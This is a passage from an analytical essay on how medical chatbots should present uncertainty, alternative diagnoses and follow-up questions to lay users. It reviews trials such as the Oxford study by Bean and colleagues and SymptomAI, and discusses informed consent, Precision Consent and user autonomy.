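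*AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews earlier studies of single decisions and reports that forcing methods reduced automatic acceptance of AI advice more reliably than explanations did. But three forcing methods failed to reduce the AI's influence when 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, and they did least for people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. These may also be the people least likely to check without a prompt.

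The methods also take effort. *An Experimental Comparison* reviews research in which the versions that most reduced over-reliance were often the ones people found frustrating, complex or cumbersome.

How much effort a check takes also affects whether it helps. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when verifying the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. Looking for one drug's name in a leaflet, for example, takes a minute, while working out from scratch which drugs interact would take days. But for a lay person, judging whether a schedule for coming off an epilepsy drug is safe is about as hard as writing one, so no pause or prompt will make that check work.

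Asking users to decide what to do before they see the chatbot's advice could work for minor complaints. The chatbot might ask whether they plan to stay at home, see a doctor this week or get help now, and then explain any difference between their plan and its advice. But users with no idea what to do would only be guessing, and a delay could be dangerous in an emergency. The question about climbing stairs avoids some of these problems because it takes only a few seconds to answer.

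### Rough values for c and d

The errors-remaining formula has so far used invented values of 0.3 for c (how often users check a marked answer) and 0.75 for d (how often a check reveals the error). The experiments suggest that 0.3 is about right for c but 0.75 is far too high for d, at least when checking means opening a link.

Estimates of c range from 25% to 55.7%. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people opened a link for 25% of wrong answers. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, people opened a link for 55.7% of answers when they saw no marks. In the Copilot experiment, people said they had relied on their own search for 34% of hedged answers.

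For d, the highest estimate is 0.37, the share of people who answered correctly after opening a link to check a wrong answer. This gives the link credit for every correct answer, although 24.2% of those who left the links closed were also correct. If 100 people open a link and 24 of them would have been right anyway, 76 could still benefit. About 13 did:

(37.0 − 24.2) ÷ (100 − 24.2) ≈ 0.17

The table assumes, as before, that the system marks 8 of every 10 errors (s = 0.8).

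| Estimate | c | d | Errors remaining out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.25 | 0.17 | 9.7 |
| Middle | 0.30 | 0.25 | 9.4 |
| High | 0.56 | 0.37 | 8.3 |

Even the high estimate leaves slightly more errors than the invented starting point of 8.2. With the middle values, 8 errors would remain even if every user checked (c = 1). These figures suggest that improving the checks matters at least as much as getting people to check, which supporters of the design have concentrated on.

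Opening a link added about a minute per question. If 2% of answers are wrong, users who check every answer spend 50 minutes for each wrong answer they reach. If checking catches a quarter of those errors (d = 0.25), they spend 200 minutes for each error they catch. If the system instead marks 20% of answers, and those contain 80% of the errors, users who check only the marked answers spend 50 minutes for each error they catch.

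These estimates are very rough. d comes from general-knowledge questions that the researchers chose because most people got them wrong. c and d come partly from different groups of people, and neither of the two experiments that recorded clicks measured both for answers with a mark. The linked pages in Kim and colleagues' experiment were probably better than many that medical chatbots cite, which would make d too high, but people with real symptoms may read more carefully, which would make d too low.

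More importantly, the figures apply only to opening links. Telling a pharmacist about a plan to halve an epilepsy drug this week would probably catch the error far more often than opening a web page. The question about the stairs might also have a high d, because the user already knows the answer and the chatbot can interpret it. None of these studies measured either kind of check.

We lack a measurement of how often a check leads someone with a wrong medical answer to choose the right action. Researchers would need to assign the check at random, so that careful people don't end up in one group. They could give everyone the same wrong answer, marked the same way, require one group to make a particular check, and compare the level of care that each group chooses. Detecting a rise in correct choices from 24% to 37% would take about 200 people per group. The link, the leaflet, the pharmacist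 and the question about exertion would each need their own group, because an average across all four could hide large differences in how well they work.

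## Do alternative explanations and follow-up questions help people choose well?

A chatbot can also guard against a wrong answer by naming other conditions that could explain the symptoms, or by asking for facts that the user left out. The evidence so far is better for asking questions. In the Oxford trial, chatbots usually mentioned a relevant condition at some point, but people often failed to pick it out. Follow-up questions make an AI's diagnoses more accurate, but it is still unknown whether people then choose better care.

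### Why a single explanation is risky

People who settle on an explanation early tend to notice whatever fits it, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Someone who has decided that the burning in their chest is reflux may remember the spicy dinner but forget that the burning began while they were climbing stairs. A common remedy is a "consider the opposite" exercise, in which people think of reasons why their first judgement might be wrong. A list of alternative explanations does part of this exercise for them.

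*What's the Difference?*, the self-diagnosis experiment from November 2026, measured how strongly an AI's opinion affects a first guess. Its 81 participants each read eight short cases. For each case, they picked one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A recorded AI voice then recommended either the same diagnosis or a different one, and they chose again. They changed their choice in 45.7% of trials when the AI contradicted them and in 1.2% when it agreed. Agreement raised their average confidence from 4.46 to 5.42, while contradiction hardly changed it (4.42 to 4.34). They took an average of 2.7 seconds to make the final choice after agreement and 6.0 seconds after contradiction.

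The researchers wrote the recommendations in advance and did not score any option as correct, so the experiment shows that the AI influenced people but not whether it helped them. Most participants were under 35, and the cases weren't their own symptoms. Still, the results suggest that alternatives matter most when the chatbot agrees with the user, because people then stop thinking. For example, a user who asks whether their chest discomfort could be reflux may look no further if the chatbot replies, "yes, that's likely." The results also suggest that a wrong alternative might just as easily lead people to abandon a correct first guess.

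### Evidence for and against each option

Hypothesis-driven support, which Miller proposed in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), goes further than a list. The system filters out unlikely options and gives the evidence for and against the rest. The user decides which ones to explore, and the system doesn't have to recommend any. In the chest case, burning after meals is evidence for reflux, while discomfort on the stairs is evidence against reflux and for angina. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) demonstrates a similar tool that gives evidence for and against each possible diagnosis on skin cancer images.

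*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) tested the idea on 302 lay people, who judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The AI was wrong about half of the houses.

| What people saw | Chose the same as the AI when it was wrong | Chose differently when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's recommendation and the evidence for it | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| The evidence for the AI's choice, without the choice itself | 54.2% | 41.3% |
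| Evidence for and against all three prices, with no recommendation | 53.3% | 24.4% |

Showing evidence on all three options instead of a recommendation reduced over-reliance by about 21 percentage points and increased under-reliance by about 7. This reduces errors overall when half of the AI's answers are wrong. If only 5% were wrong, people making 1,000 decisions would follow about 10 fewer wrong answers but reject about 63 more right ones. The two effects balance when the AI is wrong about 24% of the time, close to the 26% break-even point for first-person hedges. Withholding a recommendation therefore seems to suit doubtful answers much better than routine ones.

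The evidence can also mislead. For one house, everything the AI displayed pointed to a medium price, and everyone in a smaller follow-up group chose medium, but the price was high. Without information about the stairs, a chatbot would make the same kind of mistake by showing only evidence for reflux.

A later experiment, reported in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024), found no significant improvement in people's decisions. Participants estimated how likely it was that each of four strangers earned more than the median income, with a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. They could click to see the evidence for and against, but they engaged with it only superficially. The evidence stayed hidden until they clicked, whereas the house-price experiment displayed some from the start, which may partly explain both results. Kornowicz also cites an image-sorting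 experiment in which conformal prediction sets made people more accurate. Neither the house-price task nor the income task was medical, and most people know far more about houses and incomes than about the causes of chest pain.

### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people make medical decisions. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that someone in each scenario should consider.

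Between August and October 2024, 1,298 UK adults worked through one or two scenarios each, as if they had the symptoms themselves. The researchers randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the internet before answering) or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Everyone chose a level of care and named the medical conditions that led them to choose it.

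When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using the models, which puts its rate at no more than about 48%. The control group was also more likely to name a dangerous condition from the doctors' red-flag lists.

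The chatbots did not significantly change the level of care people chose. Across all four groups, 43.0% of choices were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and people tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was. The models alone were right 56.3% of the time, so even someone who copied the model's answer would often have been wrong.

| Share of cases | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
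|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned a relevant condition while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Chose the right level of care when given the full scenario | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Success at naming a relevant condition fell from about 95% to 69% when the models had to work from what users told them, and then to below 34.5% when users chose which suggestions to keep. In at least half of the conversations where a model mentioned a relevant condition, the user left it out of their final answer.

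### Why a bare list failed

The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users' final answers contained an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the chatbots' suggestions would have been right 34.0% of the time, so users' judgement added less than five percentage points. Users also dropped correct suggestions along with wrong ones. Conversations contained about 0.75 correct conditions on average (2.21 × 0.34), but final answers contained only 0.51 (1.33 × 0.387).

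A list of possible conditions doesn't show users how to choose between them. A doctor who hears "gallstones or an ulcer" knows which questions separate the two. The prescribers who wanted a summary of competing options had that training, but most people at home don't have it. The suggestions could also change during a conversation. In two of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the model started with correct suggestions and added wrong ones after the user gave more details.

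Naming the right condition may not be enough for people to choose well. The control group named relevant conditions more often than chatbot users did, but was no more likely to choose the right level of care. A better list of conditions might therefore not improve people's decisions unless it also links each condition to an action.

In the trial, options came up in ordinary conversation with little guidance on how to choose among them, and a well-designed list could help people choose better. The trial did not compare answers with and without alternatives.

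### Two headaches and one missing word

In the most striking pair of conversations, two people were given the same scenario, a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One also said that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o advised that person to get emergency care. It advised the other, who hadn't mentioned this, to lie down in a dark room.

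Bean and colleagues give this as an example of inconsistent answers to similar messages. The missing detail matters because sudden onset is a classic sign of this kind of bleeding. But a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, so the first person needed urgent help too. Asking "How quickly did it come on?" would probably have changed the advice. A fixed rule about stiff necks would probably have changed it too, without depending on the user's reply.

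The user who went to lie down had no reason to suspect the answer was wrong. A list with "migraine" at the top and "bleeding around the brain" at the bottom might not have given them one, since they still would not have known that it mattered how quickly the symptoms started.

### Newer models and a symptom checker that helped

The Oxford trial used three models from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated it with newer ones. Today's models would probably suggest fewer wrong conditions and ask better questions, but users may still find it just as hard to choose from a list.

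Tests of models without human users suggest that choosing a level of care remained hard for the models for some time. *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice* (Kopka and Feufel, 2026) tested ten ChatGPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, on 45 real patients' descriptions. With an ordinary prompt, the models chose the right level of care 63.3% of the time. For patients who could safely look after themselves, they were right only 13.4% of the time, because they nearly always told people to see a professional.

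Another of their prompts told the models to form a hypothesis, then revise or abandon it when facts contradicted it. This resembles a "consider the opposite" exercise, done by the model instead of the user. It raised overall accuracy to 66.7% and accuracy on self-care cases to 24.6%. A prompt modelled on how experienced people recognise familiar situations did slightly better, at 67.6% and 29.8%. Only two of the 45 cases were emergencies, so the test provides little evidence about dangerous mistakes.

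A German trial from March 2024 shows that software can improve lay people's choices. The 600 participants read a real patient's description and chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care, then chose again after seeing advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom checker. Ada raised the share of correct choices from 53.2% to 64.5%. With ChatGPT, the share barely changed, from 54.8% to 54.2%.

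Most of the difference came from people who didn't need a doctor. With Ada, correct choices in self-care cases rose from 13.1% to 36.9%, while with ChatGPT they fell from 16.3% to 8.1%. Both tools seemed to help people recognise emergencies, but there were too few emergencies to be sure. Ada's advantage in this trial therefore came mainly from correctly reassuring people, which saves them trouble but does less to prevent serious harm than recognising emergencies would.

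The trial can't show which of Ada's features made the difference. The researchers had chosen Ada because it was one of the most accurate symptom checkers, and it solved 19 of the 27 cases. Better advice alone could explain the result. Ada's format may also have helped, since it gives the likelihood of each possible condition as a number of people, such as 4 in 100. Participants saw only a results screen and never typed in symptoms, so the trial didn't test how well they could answer a symptom checker's questions.

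The same researchers interviewed 24 people as they used the two tools, and lists of conditions affected them in opposite ways. One person saw an ankle fracture listed at 4 in 100 and decided to go with the most likely explanation. Others couldn't sort through the many serious possibilities, felt overwhelmed, and decided to see a doctor quickly. If these reactions are common, a list ordered by probability could lead some people to ignore a danger near the bottom and others to see a doctor unnecessarily.

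### Questions that fill in missing facts

Doctors usually ask questions before they diagnose because a patient's history often points to the diagnosis. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched their final diagnosis in 66 cases.

In the Oxford trial, the first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read. The user mentioned more symptoms later in seven of those 16, sometimes because the chatbot asked, but never did in the other nine. One person given the gallstones scenario left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came, all of which could have pointed to gallstones. Participants had the facts written out in front of them, whereas someone with real symptoms has to remember them and work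 out which ones matter.

The largest test of follow-up questions is *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), in which a team at Google randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five versions of an AI based on Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four made sure to get more information before giving a final list of diagnoses. The researchers measured accuracy by checking whether the AI's top five diagnoses included the one a participant later reported getting from a clinician.

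All four versions that sought more information were more accurate than the user-led one, by 27.6% on average. Two of them used standard questions from medical training and listed the correct diagnosis in their top five 77.5% of the time. The two that chose their own questions did so 72.1% of the time, and the difference was not significant. Developers may therefore not need a perfect script, as long as the AI asks questions. But a top-five list still leaves the user to choose among five conditions, and the Oxford participants had trouble making that kind of choice. Breda and colleagues' accuracy results don't cover what people did next.

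People also seem to like the questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) built an AI that asks for context before answering. In a blinded comparison, participants rated it more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to their concerns than an ordinary version. Participants in their studies valued the questions even when these delayed the answer by several turns. However, these ratings don't show that the answers were correct, since people can be pleased with a wrong answer.

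### When a question makes people less careful

When an AI asks people a question, it can give them the impression that it has dealt with the matter. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday tasks such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before it answered. Each person received three answers, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task. For example, the assistant might recommend a lock that would take two weeks to arrive to someone who needed one within a week.

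| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a wrong answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered the assistant's questions accepted 60% of answers with an error on a topic it had asked about, compared with 43% of answers with an error elsewhere. A medical chatbot could cause the same problem by asking whether someone prefers tablets or liquid, then recommending a liquid that interacts with a medicine they had mentioned. The user would see that the chatbot had respected their preference and might not check further.

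Without questions, people would accept 3.9 of every 10 wrong answers, and with questions they would accept 5.2. To make up for this, questions would have to cut the number of wrong answers by a quarter, from 10 to 7.5. Breda and colleagues' results suggest that good medical questions could do this. Their user-led version put the right diagnosis in its top five at most about 59% of the time, compared with about 75% for the versions that sought more information, so missed diagnoses fell by roughly 40% or more. The comparison is rough because the acceptance rates come from a study of shopping and similar decisions, while Breda and colleagues studied illness.

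The type of question probably matters too. Zheng and colleagues' assistant asked users about their preferences, and such questions couldn't reveal that the assistant's answer broke a requirement. By contrast, the reply to a question like "Did the headache come on suddenly?" is a fact that can change the advice. Zheng and colleagues also suggest that the system should more carefully check the parts of its answer that it has asked about, since users are likely to check them less.

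### Ranking alternatives by what they change

The rule from the chest example, to separate alternatives only when they call for different actions, also works with follow-up questions. Suppose someone types, "I've had a bad headache since this afternoon." A list in order of probability might be tension headache, migraine, inflamed arteries, carbon monoxide poisoning, meningitis and bleeding around the brain. The list below orders the same six conditions by how urgently the person should act. It is an illustration, not medical guidance.

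| Check this first | It could be | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Did it become severe within a minute or so, or do you have a stiff neck, fever, confusion, weakness or trouble speaking? | Bleeding around the brain or meningitis | Call an ambulance now |
| Do other people in the building have headaches too, or does yours ease when you go outside? | Carbon monoxide poisoning | Get everyone outside, then call for emergency help |
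| Are you over 50, with a tender scalp, pain in the jaw when you chew, or changes in your sight? | Inflamed arteries in the head | Get medical help today |
| None of these | Tension headache or migraine | Rest and take your usual painkiller; see a doctor if it gets worse or keeps coming back |

Users now only have to answer questions about facts they already know or can find out, instead of deciding which disease they have, which the Oxford participants did badly. Carbon monoxide poisoning comes second here, though it might appear fourth or not at all in a list ranked by probability, because the person has to leave the building before doing anything else.

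The chatbot could also ask the questions one at a time and show only the line that applies. That would be easier to read on a phone and less frightening for someone with an ordinary headache, but it would take longer, so the ambulance question would have to come first.

This ranking will raise some false alarms. Suppose 5 of 1,000 people with a bad headache need an ambulance, and the first question identifies 4 of them. If 30 of the other 995 also answer yes, the chatbot sends 34 people to hospital to find 4 emergencies. Most people would probably accept that for a possible brain haemorrhage, though hospitals might object if millions of users got the same advice. More questions would find more emergencies and raise more false alarms, so designers need to test each question before adding it.

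### A trial of alternatives and questions

A trial would have to separate the effect of the list from the effect of the questions. Researchers could give people the same cases and a current model, and compare three kinds of answer:

- the likeliest cause and what to do about it;
- the same answer with three alternatives, in order of probability;
- the same answer with the same alternatives, each with the fact that would point to it and the action it calls for.

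Half of the people in each group would first answer two follow-up questions, which makes six groups. A seventh group would have no chatbot. Participants would type in the symptoms themselves, because leaving facts out is part of the problem. Simulating patients with AI would be cheaper than recruiting people but a poor substitute. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real users did. The simulated results also barely predicted which scenarios real people would find hard.

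In some cases the cause the AI gives as most likely should be right, and in others one of the alternatives should be right instead. The trial needs both kinds of case to show whether alternatives steer people away from wrong answers more often than from right ones. The main measure would be whether people choose the right level of care, with missed emergencies and unnecessary hospital visits counted separately. The researchers would also record how often the AI was right, since follow-up questions could improve its answers while making people less careful with the wrong ones.

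The trial would need about 390 people per group, or around 2,700 in all, to detect a rise in correct choices from 44% to 54%. If each person had one emergency and one minor complaint, it could detect a change of that size in each kind of case. Designers would have good reason to include the list ranked by action if it helped more people recognise emergencies without many more going to hospital for minor complaints. If the questions produced all of the improvement, designers could leave out the list and keep the answer short.

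## Does this approach respect the user's autonomy or add to the user's burden?

Uncertainty marks, checks and follow-up questions take the user's time and attention. Supporters of the design think people are entitled to decide about their own health and need this information to do so. Critics think the developer is handing its own quality control to a worried person. The two sides are often talking about different parts of an answer. Asking users how much a side effect would bother them respects their autonomy, since only they know, but asking them to judge how reliable a language model is mostly adds work, because hardly any of them can.

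### What informed consent requires

Doctors normally need a patient's informed consent before treating them. In medical ethics, consent is autonomous, meaning the decision is the patient's own, when it meets three conditions: the patient understands the choice, nobody controls it through pressure or deception, and it fits the patient's values. Philosophers disagree about how strict the third condition should be, since people sometimes freely do things they don't approve of. A chatbot doesn't treat anyone, but its user decides whether to rely on its advice and often carries it out alone, so the same conditions are a reasonable test of that decision.

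| Condition | What it demands of an answer | How an answer could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Plain statements of the options, their likely results and how sure the system is | It calls a side effect "rare", and the user thinks it affects one person in five |
| Freedom from control | No pressure, deception or hidden steering | It exaggerates a danger so that the user will see a doctor |
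| Fit with the user's values | Room for the user to say what matters to them | It picks the treatment that works best on average without asking what the user would give up for it |

Chia, Beck and colleagues (2026) explain in *Direct-to-Consumer AI Health Services* that courts have made the third condition part of a doctor's duty to warn. In *Rogers v Whitaker* (1992), Australia's highest court held that a surgeon should have warned a patient about a 1-in-14,000 risk of blindness, because she had made clear she was especially afraid of it. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that the risks a doctor must mention depend on their significance to the particular patient as well as their probability.

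Listing every risk as unlikely as 1 in 14,000 would take pages, so a chatbot can't meet this standard that way. It could instead ask, "Is there anything you're particularly worried about?" and then address the reply. The rule of naming an alternative only if it would change what the user does therefore needs an exception for anything the user says they fear.

### A choice between two reasonable treatments

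A person's values matter most when the medical arguments are nearly balanced. Suppose someone has four migraine days a month, and doctors would consider it reasonable either to take a preventive tablet every day or to take a painkiller whenever a migraine starts. In this invented example, the tablet cuts migraine days from four to two a month, but 20 in every 100 people who take it get drowsy, on about 20 days a month.

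On average, the tablet prevents two migraine days a month and causes four drowsy days (20% of 20). If M is how bad a migraine day is for this person and D is how bad a drowsy day is, the tablet is the better plan when:

2 × M > 4 × D, or M > 2 × D

A shop worker who loses a day's pay with every migraine might put M at five times D and choose the tablet. A lorry driver who can't safely work while drowsy might put M below D and choose the painkiller. Medical research can provide the twos and the four, but not the values of M and D.

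The average also hides something useful. Most people would have no drowsiness at all, and the rest could ask their doctor about stopping after a month. For someone willing to do that, the risk is one bad month, which makes the tablet more attractive than the formula suggests. A good answer would include this, perhaps as follows:

> Doctors would consider either plan reasonable, so the choice depends mostly on what would bother you more. With a preventive tablet every day, you'd have about 2 migraine days a month instead of 4. Of 100 people who take it, 20 feel drowsy on most days and 80 don't. If you're one of the 20, your doctor can help you stop. If you instead take a painkiller when a migraine starts, you'd still have about 4 migraine days a month, but you wouldn't need a daily tablet. Would drowsiness be a serious problem for you, for example because you drive for a living? If you'd rather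 have a recommendation, I can give you one with my reasons.

A chatbot that replied "I recommend the preventive tablet, which halves migraine days" would be accurate, but it would also have decided, without telling the user, that avoiding one migraine day is worth two drowsy days.

### Precision Consent

Chia and her co-authors propose a framework called Precision Consent for health AI that companies sell directly to consumers. They argue that a company offering a service doctors used to provide should follow the values that guide doctors when they warn patients. They would allow the service to be worse than a doctor, because for many people the alternative is no care at all, but only if consumers understand and accept that it is worse.

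Chia and colleagues' main example is DermAssist, a Google app for identifying skin conditions that launched in 2021 and closed in 2024. Its website displayed a prominent warning that the app did not provide a diagnosis, but also advertised that it could identify more than 90% of the most commonly searched skin conditions. Google's announcement compared the app's accuracy with that of dermatologists. Chia and colleagues think consumers could easily have concluded that the app did provide a diagnosis. They cite a pilot study of an AI phone app in which 54% of patients with a harmless skin lesion and a low-risk rating would have cancelled their doctor's appointment. The app was right about those patients, so the result is evidence that people treat such a rating as a diagnosis, but not that doing so harmed them.

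Even a correct accuracy figure can mislead. In another example from Chia and colleagues, a prediction model is right 94.6% of the time but finds only one of the 898 positive cases. A disease test with these results would miss nearly everyone who was ill. The researchers compare asking consumers to understand such details with asking them to read clinical trial reports before taking a drug, which nobody expects them to do.

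The framework instead matches three of a doctor's duties with techniques that developers already have:

- A doctor should do no more harm than good, so the system abstains when its uncertainty is too high and advises the user to look elsewhere.
- A doctor should warn about the risks to this patient, so the system states its accuracy for people who resemble the user in age, sex, skin tone and medical history.
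- A doctor should leave value judgements to the patient, so users set how much worse a missed illness is than a false alarm, and the system adjusts its advice.

The last of these is the most original, and a little arithmetic shows how it could work. Suppose a system estimates that a mole has probability p of being cancer, and a user thinks a missed cancer is R times as bad as a false alarm. Sending the user to a doctor is worthwhile when p × R is greater than 1 − p, which means when:

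p > 1 ÷ (1 + R)

| How many times worse a missed cancer is (R) | See a doctor if the chance of cancer is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 99 | 1% |

If the chance of cancer were 5%, the system would send the third user to a doctor but not the first two. Many classifiers use a 50% threshold by default, which treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. Hardly anyone believes that, so Chia and colleagues have a strong argument that developers are already making a value judgement for users, and often a poor one.

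But few people know whether their own R is nearer 9 or 99, and their answer might change with the wording of the question. Some would also choose a dangerously low value. At R = 1, the system would reassure a person with a 40% chance of cancer, so a developer would have to set a minimum R. The user's choice helps only if p is accurate. If the system puts the chance at 0.5% when it is really 5%, even a user with an R of 99 will get false reassurance.

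The personalised accuracy figure can also be unreliable for groups with few people in the test. Chia and colleagues expect the figure to be lower for people who were under-represented in the training data, but their own figures for DermAssist don't show this pattern. The app's first diagnosis was right 82% of the time for people with darker white skin and 84% of the time for people with brown skin. The test included only 101 people with brown skin, so the true figure for them could plausibly have been anywhere from 77% to 91%. It included only one person with the darkest skin type, whom the app diagnosed correctly, so the personalised figure for that skin type would have been 100%.

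A safer rule would be to show the lower end of the plausible range and abstain when a group is too small to measure. Each added characteristic shrinks the groups. Splitting the 101 people by sex and into three age bands would leave about 17 in each group, with a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way.

Chia and colleagues describe Precision Consent as a theoretical proposal and acknowledge that AI may never fully reproduce what a doctor does when obtaining consent. The proposal also suits an app that checks one kind of photo better than a chatbot that answers questions about anything. For a general chatbot, the most useful part is probably the division of labour, in which the developer handles technical reliability and the user handles the values, in plain language.

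### Information that overwhelms or frightens

The simplest objection is that people stop reading when there are too many warnings. An American court reasoned in 1988 that each extra warning on a product label weakens the others. Chia and colleagues accept this objection and answer that a system should mention only the risks that apply to the user. This helps, but an anxious person with several illnesses may still face a long list, and may be the user least able to deal with it.

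Talking about uncertainty doesn't have to frighten people, though. Gökmen and Demir Gökmen (2026), in *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care*, tested this on 120 adults waiting for planned surgery at a hospital in eastern Türkiye. Nurses spent five to seven minutes with each patient. They told a randomly chosen half that AI may support but doesn't replace health professionals, that the care team remains responsible for decisions, and that information from AI can be general or uncertain and needs interpreting for each patient. They invited questions from this group, and talked with the other half about routine preparation for surgery.

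| Measured shortly before surgery | Explanation about AI | Routine conversation | Difference after adjusting for starting scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (4 to 20) | 9.28 | 12.48 | 2.56 lower |
| Perceived control (8 to 40) | 25.83 | 22.62 | 3.73 higher |

These effects are large for a short conversation and are probably inflated, because the patients and nurses knew which conversation they were having and the patients rated their own feelings soon afterwards. Gökmen and Demir Gökmen calculate that a bias of 0.56 points would bring the anxiety result below the two points they consider meaningful, and they call a bias of that size entirely plausible. Removing the effect altogether would take a bias of 2.56 points, which they think is unlikely. The result for control is weaker because patients' answers to those questions were not very consistent with one another. Anxiety had also begun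 to rise again before surgery, by 0.87 points.

The trial provides little evidence about whether a chatbot could do the same, because staff gave the explanation and no AI system was involved in the patients' care. Much of the comfort may have come from hearing that a team of professionals remained responsible. A chatbot can't honestly tell someone at home the same thing, because no clinician is looking after them. Being told that information is uncertain is less reassuring when the user is asked to check it than when their surgeon will interpret it.

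Patients can also feel calmer without understanding more. The patients who heard about AI reported much less uncertainty about it, but Gökmen and Demir Gökmen did not test whether their beliefs were correct, and they acknowledge that some patients may have become too sure of AI. A trial of a chatbot's explanations would have to measure both anxiety and understanding, because an explanation that lowered anxiety by leaving people wrongly confident would fail the first condition of consent.

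### Who benefits from checks

Checks could favour people who are already well placed to protect themselves. Comparing a leaflet with an official website is easier for someone with a degree and a fast connection than for a slow reader, who may give up after a paragraph. Suppose two groups of users each receive 100 wrong answers, and the system marks 80 of them in each group. Well-educated users check 60% of the marked answers and find the error in half of those, so they catch 24 errors. Less educated users check 20% and find the error in a quarter of those, so they catch 4. Both groups are better off than they were without marks, but the well-educated group catches 20 more errors. A more accurate model that avoided 14 errors in each group would prevent the same total of 28 without creating a gap.

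These figures are invented, and good evidence is scarce. Nearly all the participants in the experiment that recorded link-opening on medical questions had university degrees, so it can't show how other people check. The Turkish trial included more people with little schooling, and 38 of its 120 patients had only a primary education. Its explanation reduced anxiety more among patients who rated themselves less able to find and use health information online (by 2.97 points, compared with 2.18 among those who rated themselves more able). This suggests that a spoken explanation can help people who have trouble with written ones. But the comparison was exploratory, the patients rated their own ability, and the outcome was anxiety rather than the quality of decisions.

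Supporters can reply that checks need not require much education. A user needs no skill with numbers or websites to answer "Does it come on when you climb stairs?", and a chatbot can read the question aloud or translate it. The user has even less to do when the chatbot abstains.

But abstention can be unfair in another way. A skin app trained on 46 people with the darkest skin type and 6,641 with darker white skin ought to abstain far more often for the first group. That would protect them from unreliable answers but also deny them a service that other people get, and some of them may have no access to a doctor. The developer has to collect more data from the people the system serves badly, because a warning to users can't fix this.

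### Compulsory pauses

A chatbot could refuse to show its advice until the user has waited or answered a question, as some cognitive forcing methods do. Critics call this paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with people's choices for their own good. Whether they are right depends on what the pause is for. The philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that if a man is about to cross a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe, and there's no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. Once he knows about the danger, he can decide whether to cross.

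Asking whether chest discomfort gets worse on the stairs before giving advice is like stopping a man to tell him that the bridge he is about to cross is unsafe. The question takes a few seconds, gives the user a reason to reconsider, and may reveal that the choice is different from what they thought. A compulsory ten-minute wait is much harder to defend if the user already understands the risk.

The total time users spend on pauses also matters. If 40 million people each asked one question a day, a 30-second pause on every question would take up about 333,000 hours of their time daily. Limiting the pause to the 2% of questions that involve possible emergencies would reduce that to under 7,000 hours. Users should also be able to skip the pause once the chatbot has told them why it is asking. Leaving that decision to them means some will skip it unwisely.

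### The order of the options

In the migraine answer, the preventive tablet comes first. Some readers will choose it for that reason alone, and putting the painkiller first would push them the other way. No order is neutral, so a chatbot that offers choices inevitably steers people a little. (A single recommendation steers them more.)

Whether the steering is acceptable depends on its purpose. Listing possible causes of a headache by urgency steers attention to the dangerous ones, and nearly everybody would want that. When two treatments are medically close, users share no such goal. The fairest approach is probably to randomize the order for each user, describe both options in equal detail, and tell users that the order means nothing. If the developer earned money from one of the options, users would have good reason to distrust any order it chose.

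A developer can measure how much the order of the options affects people's choices. If 60% of users choose the tablet when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, the order determines the choice of about one user in ten. Detecting a difference of that size takes about 390 people per version, and the developer of a large chatbot could recruit that many in minutes.

A chatbot can also steer a user based on what it remembers. If the user once complained about taking pills, the chatbot might list the painkiller before the daily tablet, or leave the tablet out. This saves the user from repeating themselves, but the old complaint may have been about a different drug. The user can correct the inference only if the chatbot states it, for example by saying, "You've told me before that you don't like daily tablets, so I've put the other plan first."

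### People who want someone else to decide

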